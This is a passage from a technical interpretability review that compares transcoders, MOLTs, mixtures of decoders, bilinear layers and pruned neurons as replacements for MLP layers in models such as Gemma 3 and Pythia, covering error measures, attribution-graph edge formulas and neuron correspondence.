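$$\hat y = \Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)\,W_{\text{left}}W_{\text{right}}\,x + b.$$

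This layer multiplies the input by one matrix and scales the result by the sum of the input's entries. A bilinear layer with 4,096 hidden units has 4,096 different pairs of directions to multiply, while this layer has one scaling factor for the whole output. Its two weight matrices have 8.4 million entries, but the output depends only on their product, which has 1.05 million. In MOLT terms, the layer is a single full-rank transform whose gate has no threshold.

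Such a function seems unlikely to explain 93% of the variance in most MLP layers by doing something nonlinear. If the sum of the inputs changes little from token to token, the layer is almost a fixed linear map, and the low FVU mostly reflects how linear Pythia's MLPs are. Or the released weights may come from different code. The card gives no linear baseline, no replacement KL and no measure of sparsity, so its figures shouldn't count for or against bilinear replacements.

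### Error and predictions can disagree

FVU weights each output direction by its variance, whether or not later layers use it. Suppose an MLP writes along two directions, one with variance 9 that no later layer uses and one with variance 1 that determines the next word. A replacement that reproduces only the unused direction has an FVU of 0.1 but ruins the prediction, while one that reproduces only the useful direction has an FVU of 0.9 and a KL of zero.

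Shabalin and Piotrowski's pruned neurons look like a mild case of this, because with a tuned linear map they beat transcoders on KL but lose to them on FVU. The pattern appeared first in Gemma 3 4B and then in the other models tested. Adding a skip path brought the FVU below the transcoders' as well but left the KL unchanged, so the error it absorbed had made no difference to the model's predictions.

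A fair comparison would train the transcoders on KL for 10,000 steps, as was done for the neurons' corrections. The corrections' training may also explain why a skip path lowers the loss in Paulo and colleagues' transcoders but not in the pruned layers, where the tuned map could already have fixed the errors that affect predictions.

Although pruned neurons predict the next token better, the public Gemma transcoders have higher replacement scores on attribution graphs at 10 to 100 active units per token. The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that passes through named units and avoids error nodes. The TopK transcoders in the comparison do not score higher than the pruned neurons.

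That score also shows how much error remains. For transcoders with 262,000 features per layer and roughly 40 to 50 active, the median score falls from 0.62 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 0.56 in the 4-billion, 0.50 in the 12-billion and 0.49 in the 27-billion version. In the largest model, about half of the influence passes through error nodes. Richer layers are meant to remove this error, so it matters whether they do or only relabel it.

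### Matching the MLP's response to small changes

Jacobian agreement is a useful further check. Lindsey and colleagues measured it on the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing* but not yet on Haiku, so their error and Jacobian results come from different models. At equal L0, the cosine similarity between the replacement's Jacobian and the MLP's was substantially higher for MOLTs than for transcoders. It also fell as transcoders grew, while MOLTs changed less. Since larger transcoders normally have lower reconstruction error, this suggests that a transcoder can get better at reproducing the MLP's outputs while getting worse at reproducing its function.

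Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, in the public transcoder at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, nearly all of the agreement with the MLP's local behaviour comes from features whose read and write directions both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. These features alone reach a cosine similarity of about 0.3, the same as the full transcoder, while the rest of the dictionary reaches about 0.05. By a slightly looser definition, such features make up only 9% of the dictionary at that depth but 64% of all feature firings. The other features, which account for the remaining third or so of firings, presumably lower the reconstruction error but add almost nothing to the agreement.

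The comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the Jacobian of a pruned MLP consists of terms taken from the true Jacobian. Neurons, and features that copy them, will therefore always align with the true Jacobian to some degree. But in late layers neurons also come close to the best score the rank limit allows, so this advantage alone doesn't explain the transcoders' low score.

Jacobian cosine can also be misleading, because a few large directions can dominate it. In many layers of the Gemma 3 models, fewer than ten neurons or features line up with the weights of the normalisation step after the MLP, and they dominate the cosine unless one divides those weights out, as Shabalin and Piotrowski do.

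A dense path can also score well on this measure. Suppose the average of the MLP's Jacobian over all tokens accounts for half of the Jacobian's squared size at each token, and the other half varies with context. A fixed matrix equal to that average then has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the true Jacobian, with no sparse units. A skip transcoder, or a MOLT with a transform that is always active, could score well in the same way. Subtracting the average Jacobian from both Jacobians before comparing them would leave only the part that changes with context, which sparse units are supposed to explain.

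### Accurate imitation by the wrong units

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained ordinary gated MLPs of several widths to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, then looked for the original neurons among the new ones. The MLP with the full 10,240 neurons had an FVU of 0.023 and contained a close match for 72.6% of the originals. The share matched fell to 28.2% at 5,120 neurons, 6.3% at 2,560 and 0.9% at 1,280, but the FVU of the smallest MLP was still only 0.152.

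A dense layer with an eighth of the neurons, storing 9.8 million numbers, can explain 85% of the variance with almost none of the original's units. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that it uses superposition to do this. A richer layer with an FVU of 0.15 on the same original layer would be no more accurate than this small opaque network, so we would need other evidence that its parts correspond to anything.

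*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transcoder with an SAE on a purpose-built model whose true write directions are known. The transcoder's normalised error was 0.01, against 0.038 for the SAE, and its write directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, against 0.465 for the SAE's. The ranking held across three seeds, two sparsity levels and several variants of the training method. The paper's explanation is that an SAE can learn features that are geometrically convenient but mechanically wrong, whereas a transcoder cannot because it has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour.

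The numbers better fit the weaker claim that, in this comparison, lower error went with better features but did not guarantee them. A transcoder with an error of only 1% still had write directions that were far off on average, since a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. That average may combine perfect matches with complete misses, but either way some of the accurate reconstruction comes from the wrong features.

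### The three measures side by side

The table compares each layer with a transcoder. A dash marks a comparison that does not seem to have been published.

| Layer | Reconstruction error | Effect on predictions | Jacobian agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOLT | Lower (Claude 3.5 Haiku, one layer) | – | Higher (18-layer model) |
| MxD | Up to ten times lower | Lower loss in four models | – |
| Skip transcoder | Lower | Lower loss (Pythia 160M) | – |
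| Pruned neurons, tuned map | Higher | Lower KL | Higher by 0.1 to 0.2 in late layers, measured without the map |
| Pruned neurons, tuned map and skip path | Lower | Lower KL | – |

No richer layer has all three measurements, and the MOLT's two come from different models. Filling in the missing measurements would help, but it would not settle whether a richer layer removes the error or hides it, because all three describe how the layer behaves as a whole. An MxD whose hidden layer had copied the original MLP would have no error, no effect on predictions and a perfect Jacobian, even though its experts would explain nothing.

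### An experiment that would separate the two cases

A comparison needs one model and one layer, with the same training data, number of parameters and L0 for every design. Layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B is convenient because it already has the public transcoder and the neuron measurements. With as many parameters as the transcoder, a MOLT would have about 3,200 transforms and an MxD about 247,000 experts. Each design should get the same KL fine-tuning, and the results should list how many numbers it uses per token next to its L0.

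The same table should include two controls, the best linear map and a small dense MLP with as many numbers as the sparse layer uses at one token. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* already has a design of this kind, in which a sparse mixture of experts and a smaller ordinary MLP are both trained to match the middle MLP of Pythia 410M. If a sparse layer beats a dense one that uses equally many numbers per token, its gates must help.

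The perturbation test asks whether the replacement $R$ changes as the MLP does when the input moves by $\Delta$:

$$\frac{\sum\big\|[\text{MLP}(x+\Delta)-\text{MLP}(x)]-[R(x+\Delta)-R(x)]\big\|^2}{\sum\big\|\text{MLP}(x+\Delta)-\text{MLP}(x)\big\|^2}.$$

A perfect replacement scores 0, and one whose output doesn't change at all scores 1. Any constant error at $x$ cancels, so adding back an error term can't improve the score. For very small $\Delta$, the test depends only on the Jacobians. Larger changes also test higher-order behavior, which matters because Shabalin and Piotrowski's measurements, like those of Lindsey and colleagues, are only first-order. Sensible choices for $\Delta$ are removing one SAE feature from the input and removing two together, since a pair can reveal an interaction that neither feature shows alone.

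This test would catch a layer that had only memorised typical outputs but not one that contained a good dense copy of the MLP, so the experiment also needs a version of each layer without its sparse choices. For a skip transcoder, that means keeping only the skip matrix. For a MOLT, it means keeping only the transforms that are open on most tokens and leaving them permanently open, and for an MxD, giving every expert the same scaling vector. It's best to retrain each reduced layer, because the parts adapt to one another during training, and deleting some without retraining would exaggerate their importance.

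Suppose the full layer has an FVU of 0.05 and the reduced one 0.10. The dense part accounts for about 95% of the variance that the full layer explains (0.90 of 0.95), so it mostly absorbed the error. If the reduced layer's FVU is instead 0.60, the choice of units explains more than half of the variance, and a good score on the perturbation test would make it likely that the units reflect something in the MLP.

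A layer that does well on one MLP should then be tested in place of all of them at once. *DifFRACT* did this for an image generator, replacing all 32 MLPs with transcoders and using no error terms, because small errors in each block can compound over the layers and over the four steps in which the model builds an image. In the images shown for ten prompts, the replacement kept the composition, the placement of objects and the broad outlines, and differed mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

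## Whether influence between features can still be computed simply

Even an accurate replacement layer helps researchers trace a behaviour only if they can calculate how much one feature contributes to another. In a transcoder graph, that contribution is an activation times a fixed number. Richer units change the formula, and most require holding more quantities constant for the contributions to be additive.

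Throughout the comparison below, a source feature $s$ before an MLP layer has activation $a_s$ and writes along $d_s$, and a target feature after the layer reads the direction $q$. The residual stream carries $d_s$ past the layer unchanged, which contributes $a_s\,(q\cdot d_s)$ to the target whatever the layer computes. The formulas give the additional contribution through the layer, treating attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants, as Ameisen and colleagues do.

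### A transcoder unit as a node

Suppose a transcoder's unit $i$ reads $e_i$, writes $d_i$ and has activation $z_i$. The source adds $a_s\,(e_i\cdot d_s)$ to the unit's pre-threshold sum, and the unit adds $z_i\,(q\cdot d_i)$ to the target's. The source's contribution to the target through this unit is therefore

$$a_s\,(e_i\cdot d_s)\,(q\cdot d_i).$$

One factor depends on what the unit reads and another on what it writes, so a graph can show the unit as a node with separate incoming and outgoing edges. With 50 active features on each side of the layer and $K$ active units, the graph has $100K$ edges.

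Dunefsky and colleagues value this formula because only the activation depends on the text. In their example, a Polish-surname feature switches on a later feature. An experiment on one input can reveal that link, but not whether an English-surname feature would have the same effect on other text. The dot product between the directions of the English-surname feature and the later feature shows this from the weights alone.

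Tracing also takes little compute. According to *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), one forward pass and one backward pass are enough to find a circuit in the graph for a given input, because that graph is linear.

The number of edges grows quickly, though. If every layer of Gemma 3 4B had a transcoder with 47 active features per token, a single token position would have about 1.2 million pairs of features in different layers. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning.

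A graph that holds attention constant can miss influence that acts through attention. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the name of a made-up organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the start of its acronym, which the model completed with "DAG". In the graph, the word "National" has almost no influence. They suspect that its main effect is on where the model attends, which the graph holds constant. In July 2025 Anthropic researchers extended these graphs to decompose attention computations too. Richer replacement layers create the same problem inside the MLP.

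### A fixed matrix beside the nodes

A skip transcoder has the same edges as a transcoder, plus one contribution through its linear path:

$$a_s\;q^{\top}W_{\text{skip}}\,d_s.$$

The skip path's matrix is the same at every token, so nothing else needs to be held constant, and the weight between two features still doesn't depend on the text. For 50 sources and 50 targets, the skip path adds 2,500 terms, whatever $K$ is.

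Including the skip paths in the edges between features hides why two features are connected. If the source feature's decoder direction $d_s$ is orthogonal to the direction $q$ that the target feature reads, and no sparse unit links them, the whole influence comes from dense skip matrices that nobody has explained. Between a feature in layer 10 and one in layer 20 there are nine such matrices, and the signal can pass through or around each one, which makes 512 routes. A backward pass sums over these routes without listing them. A researcher could instead make each skip path's output a node, which would be more useful than an error node because it would have incoming edges.

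### A transform on the edge

In a MOLT, the contribution through each active transform $t$ is, as before,

$$a_s\;\phi_t\;q^{\top}U_tV_t\,d_s.$$

A source feature's influence on a target feature is linear in the source's activation $a_s$ only if the gate's value $\phi_t$ stays constant. For a graded gate, this is a stronger assumption than a fixed set of active features, because changing $a_s$ also changes the gate's value whenever the source overlaps with the direction the gate reads.

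The factor $q^{\top}U_tV_t\,d_s$ splits into a source part and a target part only if the transform has rank 1. A transform of higher rank therefore can't be an ordinary node, and a full account needs a number for every combination of source, transform and target. With 50 features on each side and $K$ active transforms, that is $2{,}500K$ numbers, or 50,000 when $K = 20$. Computing these numbers is much easier than reading them, since passing one target direction back through a rank-512 transform at Gemma 3 4B's width takes about 2.6 million multiplications.

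A researcher can also ask why the gate opened. Before thresholding, the gate is a dot product, so the source adds $a_s\,(e_t\cdot d_s)$ to it, where $e_t$ is the direction the gate reads. This is an ordinary transcoder edge, but it measures the source's effect on the gate, so it can't simply be added to the formula above, which measures the source's effect on the target.

### A dense layer inside the edge

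An MxD needs a further assumption, because fixing its experts' gates still leaves its nonlinear hidden units. To get an edge, a researcher can replace each hidden unit's activation function with the ratio $r_h = \phi(u_h)/u_h$ of its output to its input at that token:

$$a_s\;q^{\top}\text{diag}(Ca)\,D\,\text{diag}(r)\,E\,d_s.$$

The hidden units' values then add up correctly, but the ratios differ at every token. In the GPT-2 version, with 32 active experts and 3,072 hidden units, this edge is a sum over 98,304 paths. Summing over the hidden units leaves 32 numbers, one per expert, each covering thousands of neurons.

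The original MLP has the same kind of edge, $a_s\,q^{\top}W_{\text{out}}\,\text{diag}(r)\,W_{\text{in}}\,d_s$, if the researcher freezes its neurons' ratios instead. A researcher who accepts freezing in an MxD could do the same in the original layer, with no reconstruction error. The MxD also divides the result among experts, but this is only worthwhile if the experts are interpretable.

### Edges from pairs of features

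In a bilinear layer, the output along $q$ is $x^{\top}Qx$, where $Q$ is the interaction matrix for that direction. Two different sources $s$ and $s'$ contribute

$$2\,a_s a_{s'}\;d_s^{\top}Q\,d_{s'},$$

and each source also contributes $a_s^2\,d_s^{\top}Q\,d_s$ on its own. Nothing inside the layer has to stay constant, and the weight of each pair is the same for all text. These edges don't hide a gate either, because both factors of every product appear as sources.

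The drawback is the number of pairs. With fifty sources, each target has its own 1,275 pairs, and doubling the sources roughly quadruples this. In a full graph, the sources include the active features of every earlier layer. Twenty layers with 47 active features each give 940 sources, which means 940 ordinary edges into a transcoder feature but 442,270 possible pairs into a unit of a sparse bilinear transcoder. Both members of a pair have to be explained, so the tree of causes branches at each layer.

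A bilinear layer also spreads SAE error. The source features usually come from an SAE that leaves part of the residual stream unexplained, and the layer multiplies this remainder by every feature. If the remainder is orthogonal to the explained part and accounts for 10% of the stream's squared length, products involving it account for 19% of the squared size of all the products.

### Sums over paths

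With two sparse steps, the source reaches second-step unit $j$ through every active first-step unit:

$$a_s\sum_{i\ \text{active}} W_{2,ji}\;(w_i\cdot d_s),$$

where $w_i$ is the direction that first-step unit $i$ reads and $W_{2,ji}$ is its connection to unit $j$. The active sets of both steps have to stay constant. If the graph shows the first-step units as nodes, the layer adds $100K+K^2$ edges for $K$ active units in each step. The number of complete paths grows much faster, as $2{,}500K^2$.

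Showing only the sum over paths can hide a cause. In the any-of example with two animals and one illness, both units that clip the animal count are on. Each animal contributes $+1$ through one unit and $-1$ through the other, so its edge is zero, as its entry in a sparse Jacobian would be. Drawing the two paths separately at least shows that the animals are involved.

The Jacobian SAEs of Farnik and colleagues also have two sparse stages, with the original MLP between them. The edge between an input feature and an output feature is the input feature's activation times the derivative of the output feature with respect to that activation. The derivative treats the slopes of the MLP's neurons as constant. The edges needn't add up to the output feature's activation, because a neuron's slope times its input generally differs from its output.

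The table counts the terms across one layer at one token position, for 50 active sources and 50 active targets.

| Layer | Held constant inside the layer | Terms | With $K=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | Which units are active | $100K$ | 5,000 |
| Skip transcoder | Which units are active | $100K+2{,}500$ | 7,500 |
| MOLT | The value of each gate | $2{,}500K$ | 125,000 |
| MxD, hidden units added up | Gates and hidden-unit ratios | $2{,}500K$ | 125,000 |
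| MxD, hidden units listed (GPT-2) | Gates and hidden-unit ratios | 7.68 million $\times K$ | 384 million |
| Dense bilinear layer | Nothing | 63,750 | 63,750 |
| Sparse bilinear transcoder | Which units are active | $1{,}325K$ | 66,250 |
| Two sparse steps | Which units are active in both steps | $100K+K^2$ | 7,500 |

A MOLT usually needs a smaller $K$ than a transcoder for the same error, so the last column exaggerates the difference between them.

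### Dividing a product between its factors

Several of these layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and credit for a product can be divided in more than one way. For example, if $y = x_1x_2$ with $x_1=2$ and $x_2=3$, the output is 6. The slopes with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 3 and 2, so multiplying each slope by its input gives 6 for each input, or twice the output in total.

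| Convention | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ | Credit to the pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | – | 12 |
| Half of gradient times input | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Hold $x_2$ fixed | 6 | 0 | – | 6 |
| Hold $x_1$ fixed | 0 | 6 | – | 6 |
| Pair edge | – | – | 6 | 6 |

For a sum such as $x_1+x_2$ with $x_1=2$ and $x_2=3$, gradient times input gives 2 and 3, which add up to the output. This is why transcoder graphs don't require the choice.

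Setting either input to zero lowers the output by 6, which matches gradient times input. Setting both to zero also lowers it by 6, not 12, so the halved credits give the right total for removing both inputs but understate the effect of removing one by half. The pair edge is right in both cases because the product disappears if either input is removed. When a researcher checks a graph built from halved credits by removing features one at a time, the effects can therefore be up to twice as large as the edges where a product is involved.

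In an MLP where $x_1$ is a gate and $x_2$ is the value that passes through it, holding the gate fixed attributes the whole output to $x_2$. Suppose the gate opens on Spanish text, and the gate's value of 2 is made up of 1.5 from a Spanish grammar feature and 0.5 from a Spanish place name feature. The graph shows an edge of 6 from $x_2$ but omits both Spanish features. If the model has wrongly answered in Spanish, the cause is missing from the graph. A second graph with the gate as its target would recover the cause, just as a separate analysis of attention patterns can explain where the model attends, but the researcher would then have two graphs to read.

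Halving the credits doesn't always make them sum to the transform's contribution, because a MOLT gate has a threshold. If the gate's input is 4 and its threshold is 3, its value is 1, and with a matrix output of 6 the transform contributes $1\times 6=6$. Gradient times input gives 6 to the features that pass through the matrix and $4\times 6=24$ to the features that open the gate, for a total of 30. Half of that is 15, so the threshold must receive a credit of $-9$ to bring the total to 6.

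The result also depends on the baseline that the inputs are compared with. Many experiments compare a prompt with a slightly different one. Suppose the output is $x_1x_2$, with $x_1=2$ and $x_2=3$ on the first prompt and $x_1=x_2=1$ on the second. The output falls from 6 to 1, a difference of 5. Multiplying the halved slopes by the changes in the inputs gives $1.5+2=3.5$. Integrated gradients, which average the slopes along the straight line between the two sets of inputs, give $2+3=5$. With zero as the baseline, both methods give $3+3$.

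### Gated neurons and the half rule

This choice arises at every unit in graphs built from the model's own neurons, because a gated neuron multiplies two projections of its input. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes its approach from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes a network's output backwards and divides it among each layer's inputs so that the total stays the same. It treats attention weights and normalisation denominators as constants and applies the half rule to products.

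Activation functions get a similar treatment. In Llama models, the method holds the sigmoid factor of $\sigma(g)$ constant. Writing $c$ for the sigmoid's value, the neuron's activation is $c\,g\,u$, and an upstream neuron with activation $a_s$ and write direction $d_s$ contributes

$$\tfrac12\,a_s\,c\,\big[u\,(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot d_s) + g\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot d_s)\big].$$

If the layer has no biases, the contributions of everything in the residual stream add up to exactly $c\,g\,u$. With $g=2$ and $u=3$, the activation is 5.28, of which 2.64 comes through each projection. However, freezing the sigmoid distorts the response to small changes. At $g=2$, the slope of $\sigma$ is 1.09, but the frozen version has a slope of 0.88.

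Arora and colleagues prove that the factor of one half is necessary. With the sigmoids held constant, doubling a gated MLP's input quadruples its output, so its gradient times its input equals twice its output. Without the correction, each gated MLP on a path would double the path's credit, so a path through ten of them would get 1,024 times too much. The same reasoning suggests dividing by three in an MxD with gated hidden units if its experts' gates are also allowed to vary, because the MxD then multiplies three linear functions.

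The edge weight in the formula depends on $c$, $g$ and $u$, so it changes from token to token. Neuron graphs therefore lack the fixed connections that Dunefsky and colleagues wanted from transcoders. Building these graphs also requires a selection step before computing edges, because Llama 3.1 8B has about 100 billion pairs of neurons at each token position.

Arora and colleagues start from the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores, which leaves up to 500,000 candidate edges per example. They express each edge as a flow, the share of the target neuron's activation that comes from the source multiplied by the target's credit for the model's output. If a source supplies a quarter of the activation of a neuron with a credit of 0.8, the flow is 0.2. The share is also correct for neurons with negative activations, since a contribution of $-1$ to an activation of $-4$ is a quarter.

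An edge can measure either the direct effect of one neuron on another or the total effect, which includes routes through neurons in between. On the subject-verb agreement task, direct-effect edges beat both total-effect edges and integrated gradients at every circuit size. About 100,000 direct-effect edges, far more than a person can read, preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb. The paper describes these edges as 10% of the candidates, although 100,000 out of 500,000 would be 20%.

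### How well the rule predicts interventions

Activation patching, the standard of comparison, replaces one component's activation with its value from another prompt, reruns the model and measures the change. It is accurate but needs a run for every component. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with two approximations that need a single backward pass, plain gradients and RelP, on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model must name the person who receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for plain gradients and 0.956 for RelP.

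GPT-2 has no gated neurons, so this result supports the treatment of normalisation and activation functions but doesn't test the half rule. RelP also did better in Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, which have gated neurons. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. Unlike plain gradients, RelP requires a researcher to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

Arora and colleagues found that RelP had a smaller advantage on a separate benchmark for finding the attention heads and MLP layers responsible for a behaviour. Its average error over five tasks in Llama 3.1 was 0.08, the same as the best method based on plain gradients, while integrated gradients had an error of 0.10 or more. The half rule makes the totals consistent, but on this evidence it doesn't always identify the important parts better than plain gradients do.

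Shabalin and Piotrowski used neuron graphs to study a harder-to-define behaviour, the distress that Gemma 3 27B expresses when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. They represented the distress as a vector added to the residual stream at layer 30, then used RelP to find neurons in layers 30 to 45 with a direct edge from that vector. This gave about 100 candidates at each of four token positions. A language model then kept the 41 whose top examples and most strongly promoted output words seemed related to emotion.

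Multiplying the write directions of these neurons by $-4$ reduced the average distress rating from 5.1 to 3.9 out of 10. The share of conversations rated 5 or higher fell from 66% to 31%, and scores on two standard tests of knowledge and truthfulness didn't change. The graph helped narrow the search, but the language model made the final choice of neurons based on their meaning. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the neurons matter than that the edge weights are accurate.

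### Anthropic's graphs with transforms

Lindsey and colleagues tried two ways to find out what a MOLT's transforms do. The first was to list the pairs of SAE features with the largest weight $q^{\top}U_tV_t\,d_s$ for a given transform. This doesn't require a particular prompt, but they found the lists hard to interpret.

They had more success with attribution graphs for single prompts, where they labelled each edge between SAE features with the transforms that carried it. They report cases, which they call "signs of life", where a transform performs a recognisable computation on the feature it carries.

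Other edges were less informative. Many passed through transforms that activate on common words such as "is" or on the word "Assistant". Knowing that the current word is "is" does little to explain why one feature should turn into another, so the explanation has to lie in the matrix. An attention head that attends to the previous token presents a similar problem, since it is hard to describe the head's effect even though its attention pattern is simple.

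Some transforms seemed redundant. In one graph, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a transform whose gate also opens on France. Since the gate and the matrix both respond to France, a transcoder unit that reads "France" and writes "Paris" would explain as much with one node. The edge, which treats the gate as fixed, can also mispredict the effect of larger changes. If the gate is graded, with a negligible threshold, and both it and the matrix's output are proportional to the France activation, doubling that activation quadruples the contribution, but the edge predicts that it only doubles.

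The evidence so far consists of individual examples. Lindsey and colleagues call graphs with transforms "somewhat more unwieldy" than transcoder graphs. They suspect that low-rank transforms encourage narrower and more interpretable roles than the full-rank experts of an MxD, but hadn't compared the two. Their idea of describing rare concepts by the transforms that produce them would complicate the graphs further, because some edges would pass through a chain of transforms in consecutive layers.

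### Connections that never matter

Lindsey and colleagues presume that the lists of raw weights were hard to read because of interference, which also affects transcoders. Features in superposition overlap, so almost every pair has a nonzero weight between them. Many of these weights have no effect on the model's behaviour, because the two features are never active together or because the target's threshold removes them.

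A rough calculation shows how interference can hide a real connection. In 2,560 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 0.02 in magnitude. Suppose a feature has a real connection to one source with a dot product of 0.05, and an earlier layer has 262,144 features in random directions. By chance, about 3,000 of them will have a dot product with the feature that is larger than 0.05 in magnitude. A connection of 0.3 would still stand out, so interference mainly hides moderate and weak connections. Real features don't point in random directions, and those with related meanings probably overlap more than this.

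An attribution graph removes most of the accidental connections because it includes only active features. With 47 features active in the earlier layer, about one accidental connection would exceed 0.05 every two tokens on average. This explains why Lindsey and colleagues could interpret transforms within graphs when the raw weights were unreadable. Ameisen and colleagues also found that the weights of their cross-layer transcoders were often less interpretable than the graphs for single prompts, though they used the weights to explain the addition of small numbers.

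The weight in the transcoder formula is the same for every input, as Dunefsky and colleagues say, but it doesn't show whether the connection matters on any input, which limits its usefulness. Weighting each connection by how often both features are active in a large sample of text would help, but it would lose the advantage of reading the model's behaviour from weights alone.

Sparsely connected transcoders try to remove interference during training. A reader commenting on *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes a similar project that would have trained features to make the attribution graph itself sparse, using gradients between feature activations. The reader gave up early because the method seemed to need too much computation and was awkward to implement.

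The same remedy would need an even larger mask for a MOLT. A transcoder's mask has one entry for each pair of features, but a MOLT's needs one for each combination of source feature, transform and target feature. With 262,144 features on each side of a single layer and 3,200 transforms, the MOLT's mask would have about $2\times10^{14}$ entries.

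## Whether the units can be understood and are found again

A transform on an edge of an attribution graph needs a label that describes both its condition (the text on which its gate opens) and its function (what its matrix does to the input). A list of favoured output words can describe a transcoder feature's function but not a transform's, because a transform has no fixed write direction.

### Reading conditions and reading functions

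Lindsey and colleagues studied when MOLT transforms activate by looking at examples of text that activate them, as researchers usually do for features. The transforms seemed about as easy to understand as transcoder features, which isn't surprising, since a transform's gate has the same form as a transcoder feature's encoder. Transforms in early layers selected particular tokens, and those in middle and later layers selected more abstract properties of the context. The conditions that activate high-rank transforms seemed just as clear as those for low-rank ones. They report these impressions without scores or a blind comparison.

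It was harder to tell what a transform does than when it acts, both from the lists of feature pairs and from many of the graphs for single prompts. For many transforms, the evidence therefore supports a label only for when they act.

Barez and colleagues give "add 3" and "rotate a vector" as examples of operations that are more natural to describe than the features on either side of them. As an illustration, they suggest that a MOLT could represent modular addition as a learned rotation, but they report no measurement.

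Even a perfect rotation would take some work to recognise. The usual way to take a matrix apart, the singular value decomposition, expresses it as a sum of pieces that each read one direction and write another. A rotation scales every direction in its plane equally, so the decomposition isn't unique and the individual directions mean nothing. A researcher has to compare what the matrix reads and writes across the whole plane. If the model writes its answer into a different plane, the researcher can't measure an angle without knowing where each digit lies in both planes.

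The interaction matrices of a bilinear layer avoid part of this problem. Choosing an output direction fixes what a unit does, so the matrix only has to describe when the unit does it, and Pearce and colleagues could often summarise that with two eigenvectors. But their method needs a good dictionary of output directions.

### What the Mixture of Decoders tests measure

The most systematic interpretability tests of a richer layer are in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*. Oldfield and colleagues use 34 probing tasks, which test whether a single unit's activation predicts a yes-or-no property of a text. In 24 of them, the property describes the whole text: the topic of a news article, the programming language of some code, the sentiment of a review, the language of a European Parliament speech, or the profession described in a short biography. They average each unit's activation over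 the text and take the 100 units whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. They train a classifier on each of these units alone and report the best one.

MxD experts were competitive with transcoder features on these tasks. On average, they did slightly worse on the other ten, where the text ends with a person's surname and the classifier must predict the person's occupation or gender, or whether the person is alive. Oldfield and colleagues also looked for units for compound words, but found no predictive ones in their trained models.

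These tests involve only the experts' conditions. They use the gate's value before the top-$K$ selection, which is a dot product with the layer's input and doesn't depend on the expert's matrix. Randomly shuffling the scaling vectors $c_n$ among the experts would ruin the layer's output but leave every probing score unchanged. The scores are also hard to interpret without an untrained baseline, because random weights did well on a similar test by Ye and colleagues.

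A steering experiment comes closer to the experts' functions. For each of the first 100 experts, Oldfield and colleagues add a multiple of the expert's output to the output of the MLP:

$$\hat y = y + \lambda\,W_n z, \qquad \lambda = 100.$$

For a transcoder feature, they add $\lambda d_n$ instead. The model then writes ten 32-token continuations of "Let's talk about". Two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, rate how fluent the ten texts are and how much they share a concept, theme or pattern. The experts again scored similarly to the other layers, with a similar tradeoff between a shared theme and fluency.

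The judges never see what normally activates the expert, so the test can't show whether its effect is related to its condition. An expert that fires on the names of months and makes every continuation about football could get a perfect score. All ten texts also start from the same three words, so they show little about how the expert's effect depends on the input, which is what distinguishes it from a fixed vector. Finally, the same $\lambda$ can produce changes of very different sizes in the two kinds of layer, which makes their scores difficult to compare.

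In a stricter test, a researcher could describe a transform from its effect on some input features, then have a judge use the description to predict its effect on other features. No one seems to have published such a test of transforms or experts.

### Features that copy neurons

A unit with a clear label may still correspond to nothing in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with the MLP's own neurons to look for a correspondence. They call a feature a neuron feature if its read direction is close to one of a neuron's two effective encoders and its write direction is close to what the same neuron writes. They count directions as close if their cosine similarity is above 0.6 in some analyses and 0.7 in others.

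The table gives their results with the 0.6 cutoff for public transcoders with about 262,000 features, placed two thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model.

| Model | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The share of dictionary features that match neurons grows with model size, partly because larger models have more neurons while the transcoder stays the same width. But in the 27B model, about 97,000 features match neurons, and the layer has only 43,008 combinations of a neuron and a sign, so many neurons must have several copies in the dictionary.

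The stricter cutoff gives lower numbers. Averaged over the second half of each model's layers, neuron features account for 14% to 59% of activations in 13 public transcoders, and more than half in seven of them. In the first half of the layers, the range is 10% to 46%. So the claim that most late-layer activity comes from copies of neurons holds for many transcoders, but depends on the cutoff and the layer.

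The copies also don't behave exactly like the originals. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the median neuron feature fires about a third as often as its neuron. When a neuron feature is the strongest at a token, its neuron typically ranks about 12th in the MLP, but when the feature is the 32nd strongest, its neuron ranks about 250th. Features matched to neurons by write direction alone correspond even less closely. In a sample of 238 pairs chosen only for similar write directions, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well the neuron's activation separated tokens where the feature fired from those where it didn't. In 29% of pairs the score was below 0.7, where 0.5 is chance, so the features in these pairs have a similar effect to their neurons but fire under different conditions.

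Their case studies fit the same pattern. Anthropic researchers had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that fire at particular character positions in a line and help the model decide where to break it. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest features of this kind followed the response of a single neuron.

### Finding the same feature twice

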